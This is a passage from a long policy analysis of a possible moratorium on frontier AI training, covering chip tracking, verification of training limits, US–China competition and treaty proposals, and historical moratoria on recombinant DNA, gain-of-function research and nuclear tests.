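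| Chips | Approximate power | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 9.5 months | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 79 years | 9.5 months |

Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. *The Closing Window* notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a few, and that the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte. A single server with eight recent chips can hold them in memory. Inspectors could therefore hope to find a large training run, but probably not every copy of a dangerous model.

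### Following chips from the factory

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, only three firms make the fast memory they need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. With these companies' cooperation, officials could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. If the records proved unreliable, governments could stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible for now.

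Chips are harder to track after they are sold. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require a way to check the location of advanced chips after export. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that in early December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed agreed to attach it to the defence package, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The bill is meant to stop smuggling to China. Enforcing a moratorium would also require tracking chips inside the United States, where most of them are.

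The Commerce Department could choose between inspections, statements from chip owners and location signals. To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a message and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot speed it up. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

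The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called such tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives responded "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group, says prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips.

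Nvidia has since begun to require foreign companies that rent out AI chips to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips, well under 1% of the world's total, and that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for refusing it. Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia cannot use the software to switch off a chip.

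Inspections work with any chip, but they have to be unannounced. The blogger Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill mentions only "periodic" audits, which could give an owner time to move chips before the inspectors arrive. Chip smuggling is already a large business. In March the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

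A government also needs to know who is using the chips, since many developers rent them. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on rented chips requires a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies, among others, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s, which could do 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days. Suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that refusing to provide enough information counts as a warning sign. A moratorium could apply similar checks to every large customer, but it would need a firmer legal basis. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)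 doubts that Commerce has authority for all of this rule. The letter that took Fable offline raises the same question about remote access.

### Finding the chips already in use

A halt would also have to cover the AI chips already in use. Owners would register their clusters, and inspectors would visit to count the chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin at once if governments allowed access. The difficulty would be finding unregistered clusters.

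Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Most of those are probably in ordinary commercial use, but 1% of them, gathered in one place, could do 10^24 FLOP in three days.

Satellites can find a site with 10,000 H100s fairly reliably because it needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a small building. The cooling units for 1,000 chips resemble those on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one small test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but these results are for data centres that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a deliberately hidden site with 10,000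 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out. Electricity records are of limited help because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a 100-chip site.

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would move AI chips into monitored data centres and regulate clusters as small as 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to do 10^24 FLOP, so a smaller cluster is a minor threat on its own. The drawback is that many universities and small companies would have to give up their own machines and use remote ones.

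Distributed training, which splits one training run across separate sites, could undermine such a limit. Today's methods work best when the chips are close together, but AI companies keep publishing better ways to spread a run out. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or having internet providers look for suspicious traffic, but concedes that a competent adversary might evade the providers' detection.

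### Telling training from permitted inference

Once the chips are in known places, inspectors have to check that they are running existing models rather than training new ones. The surest method is to switch the chips off and check that they stay off, but that would take away the benefits of existing models. If chips rent for $2 an hour, idling 100,000 of them costs $4.8 million a day in lost rent.

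A less drastic method is to measure the electricity each chip uses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and found no published false-alarm rates as of April. Kimpson reported some in November in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026). He clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He then gave a detection program examples of only permitted work (answering requests and sitting idle) so that it would flag anything else.

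The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised it in several ways. In a separate test of continuous monitoring, the program caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Earlier programs that learned from examples of training were about 97% or 98% accurate overall, but one caught only 43% of a disguised kind of training it hadn't seen before.

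These results are encouraging, but they come from one chip and a very small model, and Kimpson did not test an operator who kept adjusting the disguise to beat the detector. The method also depends on a recording of permitted work. If the operator tampers with that recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of failure, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely.

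False alarms could also be a problem at scale. At Kimpson's rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could perhaps ignore isolated alarms, since a large run would trigger alarms on thousands of chips at once, but someone would have to test this on a real cluster.

Another approach is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to the outside. A chatbot's answer is only a few kilobytes of text, but groups of chips training a trillion-parameter model together may have to exchange about two terabytes of adjustments at every step. Slow links would therefore allow inference while making a large shared training run impractical. Installing them requires physical access but no access to the company's code. Better distributed training would weaken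 this method by reducing how much data the groups have to exchange.

Inspectors could also check a company's account of what its chips have done. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all traffic into and out of a data centre. The operator would later have to show that the work it declared matches the fingerprints. This could reveal undeclared work, but somebody would still have to decide whether the declared work was legal. Inspectors could check by rerunning samples of the declared work, but they would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak secrets.

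The lower the limit on training compute, the larger the share of chip use inspectors must verify. In 30 days, 100,000 chips can do about 10^26 FLOP. If inspectors verified 97% of that work, the remaining 3% could hide a training run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That run would be well under a limit of 10^26 FLOP but three times a limit of 10^24.

Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to show that known chips are not doing a large training run. They are more confident about locating chips. Their third goal is to verify that a country has tested the model it says it tested. Secure areas on existing chips could soon allow simple versions of this check, but a determined state might be able to defeat them, and the tests themselves are still immature. Overall, they think verification is probably feasible even at short notice if governments accept intrusive inspections, which are needed because most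 of the technical substitutes will take years to develop.

### Checking limits on research

Restrictions on research would be harder to enforce than restrictions on large training runs, because experiments can be small. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. He knows of no way to find every cluster that size.

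But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them at scale takes more chips. Scher's most useful proposal is to have inspectors check the training code on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods, so that a secret project could not use those clusters to scale up its discoveries.

Scher lists 28 measures. Companies known to work on frontier AI could have permanent auditors on site, as American nuclear power plants have had since 1978. They could also register research plans in advance, keep records for inspection, and let an AI system screen their code so that human inspectors saw only suspected violations. At least five employees from different divisions might have to sign statements that their company was doing no forbidden research. He suggests using interviews, search warrants, intelligence gathering and sting operations against secret projects. Interviews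 and signed statements could start quickly, but most checks on chips need more development.

Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort spent on it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative. The estimate seems plausible for large companies, which have investors and lawyers to worry about, but less so for a secret government laboratory, whose staff would be obeying orders. AI systems that did the research would also be easier to hide than scientists.

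### From a tip-off to a conviction

Employees may be the best source of information about a hidden project, because they know what the work is for. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and Scher notes that it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

The Senate has passed a similar scheme for chip smuggling, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that it would pay whistleblowers the same share, bar employers from retaliating, and require an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. That deadline would be too long for a moratorium, since a 29-day training run could finish before the investigation began. Whistleblowing also works less well as projects shrink, because they have fewer potential informants.

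Acting on a tip usually requires a search. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in, though they do not need evidence of a particular violation. The Court makes exceptions for a few closely regulated businesses, such as mining and gun dealing. Congress could try to add large AI data centres to that group, or make consent to inspections a condition of running one.

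Inspectors could stop a suspicious run before anyone had proved a crime. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that when all the chips are in one monitored building, the operator can cut their power from a single point. A conviction would take much longer, because an unusual electrical signal might justify a visit, but a jury would want to see training code, saved weights, internal messages or a witness. An agency can impose fines with less proof than a prison sentence requires, so fines are probably the more realistic punishment for borderline cases. The law should also require companies to preserve their records, with a separate penalty for destroying them, because otherwise a guilty company might benefit from deleting everything.

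### Privacy, trade secrets and military sites

Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Reading researchers' messages or screening what people ask a chatbot would reveal far more about their private lives than counting chips in a warehouse. A short halt on large training runs could mostly avoid the intrusive measures, but a long one that restricted research probably could not.

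Companies would worry more about their trade secrets. An inspector who reads training code could pass a valuable method to a rival, and a system that collects many companies' secrets would attract spies. Fingerprints and electrical sensors reveal less than code does, but these methods are less developed. Koopmanschap and Barten left legal, commercial and sovereignty problems out of their assessment, and concede that these problems may defeat monitoring before technical limits do.

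Military data centres are the most awkward to inspect. An army could train a forbidden model in one that inspectors cannot enter, but inspectors who are let in may see military secrets unrelated to AI. *The Closing Window* cites the START nuclear treaties, under which Washington and Moscow let each other inspect very sensitive weapons sites. The treaties are an encouraging sign that governments might agree to such inspections, but missiles are much easier to count than computations.

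### What governments could not undo

Barnett asks in *The Closing Window* how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and whether they could get it back. He classifies 15 developments:

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new methods, including longer inference; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of AI that can operate without people |
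| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of chip production; distributed training; failed research limits; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
| Reversible | Subverted chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal of verification; weak deterrence |

The developments in the first row mostly involve knowledge or software, which people can copy and cannot verifiably destroy. Barnett therefore wants governments to start tracking chips and developing monitoring tools now, even if they never order a halt.

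These ratings are his judgement, and he gives no dates or probabilities. He admits that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance. He sees this as a reason to act early, but a sceptic could reply that the same argument would have justified acting at almost any time in the past decade. His case is stronger for the cheap measures than for the intrusive ones, and the United States already wants some chip tracking for its export controls.

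Delaying a halt would make it harder to monitor. If algorithmic progress is tenfold a year, a dangerous model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take 100 in two years. Inspectors would then have to find hardware that fits in a shipping container, rather than a site that satellites can see.

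## Whether a country can halt while rivals continue

The usual objection in Washington is that an American moratorium would hand the lead in AI to China, where companies would build the dangerous systems anyway and an authoritarian government would control them. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. How much the United States would lose by halting depends on how big its lead is and how fast that lead would shrink.

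### The size of the American lead

Most estimates put the best Chinese models between four and nine months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI finds that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, judged in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that a Chinese model released in June was about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from the previous December. Its hacking ability matched that of an Anthropic model only four months older.

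A single release can change how large the gap between American and Chinese AI seems. When the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3 in July, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index that month but ninth by mid-September. By late November its successor scored 47 on the index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that the gap could grow to nine months, because Washington has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad and American developers have become better at blocking distillation.

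Test scores can also make the gap look smaller than it is. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3% in October. But leading models all score close to 100% on some tests. In CAISI's July results, the Chinese model scored 98.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, the Chinese model scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

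ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the usual estimates of China's lag, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before release, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

### What Chinese developers learn from American ones

Chinese developers would probably slow down somewhat if American ones stopped, because they would have less to copy. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused them of using "malicious" distillation to extract abilities from American models. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on it.

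ChinaTalk cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the top American laboratories should be about 13 months ahead of the Chinese ones because they have about 16 times as much computing power. IFP estimates that distillation closes about half of that lead, leaving roughly the gap that Epoch AI observes. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese developers gain slightly more than distillation alone provides, since they also hear about promising methods and buy training data cheaply a few months after American companies paid full price.

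ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate AI without an agreement with China and probably stay ahead. For instance, if American companies delayed each new model's release by six months, Chinese companies would also have to wait six more months to distill it. But ChinaTalk considers only release delays and partial limits on computing power or automated research. A moratorium would stop American progress altogether and eventually erase any lead.

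### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates how long that would take. In the simplest version of the model, the follower makes progress in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount of capability, a, each month. Diffusion, which covers everything it learns from the leader, closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is G₀ when the leader halts, the follower catches up after

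T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + u), where u = δG₀/a

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. Suppose diffusion closes 13.2% of the gap each month and is at first 3.9 times as fast as the follower's own research. Then T* is ln(4.9)/0.132, or about 12 months, although the follower was only six months behind. Catching up takes this long because the follower has less to copy as the gap closes and must finish mostly through its own research.

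How long a six-month lead lasts therefore depends on how much the follower was relying on the leader:

| Share of the follower's progress that came from diffusion | How long a six-month lead lasts |
|---|---|
| None | 6 months |
| 50% | 8.3 months |
| 80% | 12.1 months |
| 90% | 15.4 months |

The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan took it and the six-month lead from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and worked backwards to find the share of diffusion that would make the two figures consistent, which is about 80%. IFP's estimate suggests that Chinese developers rely heavily on American work, but it measures something different and doesn't show that the share is as high as 80%.

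The leader would also be barely ahead for much of that year. With the same numbers, less than a third of the original gap would remain after six months. That might not reassure a government that wants its lead for military reasons.

Gan also simulates what happens when the leader slows down and the follower keeps racing. The simulation starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. It gives these probabilities of catastrophe:

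| What the leading country does | If the first country to finish ends the danger from both | If both countries continue to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Halts for 12 months but continues safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Spends 5% of its compute on capability research and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Slows down whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
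| Lets researchers use only models that are some months old | 87% | 97% |

If the first country to finish ends the danger, the risk ceiling and the rule about older models make the world less safe, even though both lower the risk from the leader's own AI. They slow the leader most at the end, when models are most capable, which gives a less careful follower time to catch up. Amodei's proposed waiting period before a company uses a new model to build its successor is similar to the rule about older models.

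These percentages rest on the AI Futures Project's guess that uncontrolled development in one country has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, so they are not forecasts. The benefit of a one-sided halt also depends on whether the leader can make everyone safe by finishing first. If it can't, a 12-month halt lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%.

### Why an agreement could weaken over time

If both countries stop, neither loses ground to the other, but each has a reason to cheat. In Gan's main example, a pause that both countries keep is worth 2.5 to each, and a race is worth 1.0 to each. A country that secretly resumes development without being caught gets 3.2, while the country still pausing gets 0.6. If the other country discovers the cheating in time, it also resumes development and both race again.

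With a probability p of timely discovery, cheating is therefore worth 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p). This falls to 2.5 when p is about 32%, so fairly weak monitoring can make cheating unattractive. But monitoring at that level would still fail to detect about 68% of any attempted breakouts in time, and a government that feared a catastrophe might want much better odds.

Discovery is timely only if it comes before the follower has caught up. At the start of the pause, that leaves 12 months. But both countries continue to accumulate chips, and in Gan's scenario their compute doubles every six months. A secret project that starts later has more computing power and catches up sooner, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed. Inspectors have to find it faster, which costs more:

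| Months since the pause began | Time to respond to a breakout | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

Each country gains 1.5 more from a pause than from a race, so it will not pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. The cost of monitoring reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, after which the agreement no longer holds.

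Gan finds that several changes would move that date. If the agreement also commits the follower to match the leader's safety research, cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable, and the agreement holds until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, it holds until month 31.8, when the planned 36-month pause is so near its end that a follower that cheated could not catch up before the leader restarts. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement is possible. If the leader takes two months to restart after discovering a breakout, the agreement holds only until month 10.9.

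An agreement is harder to keep between near equals. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too short for any agreement at the original cost of monitoring. But the follower must also have enough to gain from an agreement. If a race would give the leader 60% of the control rather than half, the agreement holds for only 2.9 months, because the follower has less to lose by cheating. American chip controls could help an agreement by slowing China down, or hurt it by convincing China that it would get a poor share.

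I would put little weight on the exact dates — Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, and no data supports them.

When Gan uses the simulation's own risks instead, the agreement holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4. With a much lower risk of catastrophe, it fails almost at once. The more robust general point is that a halt gets harder to police as unused chips pile up, so a limit on making new chips would help.

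### A treaty led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and colleagues, proposes a treaty limiting AI training, research and chips that could last for decades. They estimate that if only the United States halted, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China halted too, someone elsewhere would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They therefore want nearly every country to join.

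Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, the United States and China would be the first members of a governing Executive Council, and other powerful states could join later. The council would be kept small so that it could change the rules quickly. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections, but the two countries could also use their own intelligence agencies to check on each other, since neither would trust the technical body completely.

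Countries that joined would get security and access to computing for permitted uses. Those that refused could face sanctions, visa bans and a cut-off of AI chips. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the members would disrupt the attempt.

Disruption is the most dangerous part of the plan. It could mean a cyberattack on a data centre or, at worst, a military strike, and some of the countries that might refuse have nuclear weapons. The evidence used to justify it could also be wrong. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of weapons programmes that did not exist, and a training run is easier to confuse with innocent activity than a weapons factory is. The two countries judging the evidence would have a commercial interest in keeping others behind.

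Cutting off chips is much safer and might be enough for some years, until better methods reduced the number of chips needed.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would also mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, exposing some secrets to inspectors and creating some openings for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing to superintelligence is worse. A reader who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% rather than their 10% could reasonably refuse to threaten other countries over that risk.

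### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published a different proposal, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. It describes a world in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed to the plan, explains how it would work:

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones. The group thinks they could find 98.5% of them.
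2. They move the chips to data centres that both sides can audit.
3. Companies train better models there, up to a ceiling on capability that both countries raise at the same time.
4. In the mid-2030s the countries stop at the level of the best human experts, and use those AI systems to work out how to make more capable ones safe.
5. Around 2040, if that work has succeeded, development continues.

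Most of Plan A is regulated development, with a moratorium of about five years near the end. Life would still change quickly. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s.

The group rejects a permanent halt because it expects any agreement to collapse eventually. It estimates that a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to become decisive, so the countries should finish before then. Other countries that follow the rules would get data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth.

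On this view, China might agree to a shared ceiling because it is losing the race and would prefer a tie. A simple freeze would keep China several months behind for as long as it lasted. But the prospect of a tie makes a shared ceiling unattractive to an American president who thinks the United States can win.

Critics doubt that the plan would survive a serious disagreement. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that each side would still have to trust the other's initial declarations, the monitoring equipment and the people who settle disputes. He adds that, by the project's own account, work on several essential monitoring systems is behind schedule or has not started. Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan explains how governments would see what computers are doing but has no procedures for making decisions.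 For example, someone would have to rule on whether a Chinese model had passed the ceiling if American auditors thought it had and Chinese auditors disagreed.

Plan A's five-year moratorium is also longer than any agreement in Gan's main example. Joint control of chip production and cheaper monitoring could extend it, but the plan needs both to work well.

### What Washington and Beijing want

President Trump has shown no interest in such a deal. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", Roll Call reports. Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington the same week. Sanders urged Trump to work with Xi on a ban on superintelligence. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked only for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". By early December the two governments had not agreed to halt training.

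American officials have treated both a shrinking lead and a large one as reasons to continue. When Kimi K3 seemed to close the gap in July, Sacks argued that the country must not slow itself down with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In September Trump thought the gap was large and wanted to keep it that way. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down. None had a clear answer. If no lead is ever large enough, export controls that widen it will not lead to a halt, whatever their supporters intend.

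China's position is less clear. Its officials warn that AI threatens security and governance, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. But cooperation can mean sharing technology and setting standards, neither of which requires a halt. Chinese leaders might also suspect that an American proposal to halt was meant to preserve the American lead, especially if the United States was still restricting chip exports to China.

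Some people want a treaty before any mandatory American pause. Casar replied that letting companies set rules according to their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a good argument for binding rules, but it doesn't address what China would do in the meantime.

### Halting alone, conditionally or by treaty

A unilateral halt is the quickest option because it needs nobody else's consent. Since American companies hold the lead, an American halt would also stop progress at the frontier until a Chinese company caught up, perhaps six to 12 months later. People who mainly fear losing control of AI might welcome that delay, because an uncontrollable system is dangerous whoever builds it, but those who mainly fear Chinese military power would see only the lost lead. By most estimates, the United States could halt for three months without losing its lead, while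 a two-year halt would almost certainly put China in front.

Congress could instead pass a halt that takes effect only when China adopts a comparable one. The United States would give up nothing if China refused, and Beijing would know that American companies would stop if China did. But a president who opposed the halt could refuse to certify that China had complied, and each government might wait for the other to move. China could also announce a halt and continue in secret, so certification would need inspections almost as thorough as a treaty's.

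A compromise would be to halt for three months and extend the halt only if China joined. By Gan's simple formula, with a six-month lead that would last 12 months, about 59% of the capability gap would remain at the end. The United States would have shown it was serious by giving up part of its lead, but could still resume development ahead of China. Three months is very little time to negotiate inspections, so the two governments would need to do most of that work beforehand.

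Of these options, only a treaty could support a halt of several years without giving either country the lead. It is also the slowest option, and even Plan A forecasts no deal before 2029. The United States cannot credibly promise to stop its companies unless it has the legal power to do so. Congress could create that power now and make its use conditional on China's actions, which would give American negotiators something definite to offer.

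## How earlier moratoria held and ended

Scientists and governments have halted dangerous work before. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear weapons tests from 1958 to 1961. In 1974 biologists agreed to postpone certain genetic experiments, and in 2014 the US government stopped funding research that could make some viruses more dangerous. People usually call all three moratoria, though none was a general legal prohibition.

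### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different organisms, producing "recombinant" DNA. They usually copied it in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Some worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread drug resistance or cancer.

In a 1974 letter to *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other linked DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The halt was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

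Nobody inspected laboratories during the pause on recombinant DNA research, but the field was small, and a scientist who broke the pause would have had to keep quiet about the results. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested but that the pause was "universally observed". Without inspections, this can only mean that no violation became known.

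In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) records that riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and that scientists would continue to put off a few of the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these principles into guidelines in 1976.

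The pause lasted only seven months and produced little new evidence about the hazards. It ended because scientists had agreed on ways to contain the molecules, the second of the letter's two conditions. Experiments later in the decade suggested that the danger was smaller than many had feared, and NIH gradually relaxed its guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy that covers all biological hazards and reduces bureaucracy for low-risk work.

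### Gain-of-function research, 2014–17

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other biological agent new or stronger abilities, often to find out whether it could evolve them naturally. In 2014 US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu. That October, NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) announced that the government was stopping new funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. Scientists could still study natural strains and run computer models.

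The U.S. Government (2014) said it had stopped work under federal contracts but only asked researchers with existing grants to pause voluntarily. Privately funded work could continue. Compliance was fairly easy to check because officials already had the grant applications. NIH wrote to the leaders of 18 projects and asked them to judge whether the pause applied to their experiments.

Agency heads could exempt research from the funding pause if it was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that the pause eventually affected 21 projects, 10 of which got funding through exemptions.

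The pause was to end when the government adopted a new policy, which officials expected to take 12 months but took 38. In the meantime, an advisory board and an outside risk assessment concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. In December 2017, NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) introduced a requirement that the health department review work on enhanced viruses that could cause a pandemic before funding it.

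Francis Collins, who ran NIH, did not think the new policy changed much. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch welcomed the formal review but thought reviewers should reject such experiments. The health department, HHS, later listed only three projects that it had reviewed under the policy, two of which the pause had halted. The government's condition for ending the pause was that it write a policy, so nobody had to show that the experiments had become safer.

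### The renewed restrictions of 2025

Stricter rules on gain-of-function research were due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), but President Trump replaced them the day before. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) ordered a suspension of federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy.

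The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. A geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH had told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The suspension continued after the policy came out, and would end only when agencies had issued their own guidance and set up the new reviews.

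The suspension also covered far more than three viruses. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted more than 40 suspended awards in July 2025, at least 22 of them related to tuberculosis. An NIH official had flagged another 172 for possible suspension.

The 2026 policy permanently bans federal funding for the most dangerous experiments and sends borderline ones to an independent review body. That body can audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their work is not dangerous, and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. Stopping privately funded work would still require a new law. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes a microbiologists' society that thinks the policy's broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

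### Nuclear tests, 1958–63

In the summer of 1958, American and Soviet experts meeting in Geneva concluded that a network of monitoring stations could detect most nuclear tests. President Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October while the three nuclear powers negotiated a permanent ban. Britain and the Soviet Union also stopped, although the Soviets set off two last bombs in early November.

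The halt applied to all nuclear weapon tests, but each government decided for itself what counted as one. Scientists at Los Alamos continued very small experiments whose nuclear reactions released less energy than a pound of TNT, on the theory that these were not weapon tests. With no inspectors, each side relied on its own seismographs and on aircraft that collected radioactive dust. These methods worked well for large explosions in the air, but a small underground test was much harder to tell from an earthquake.

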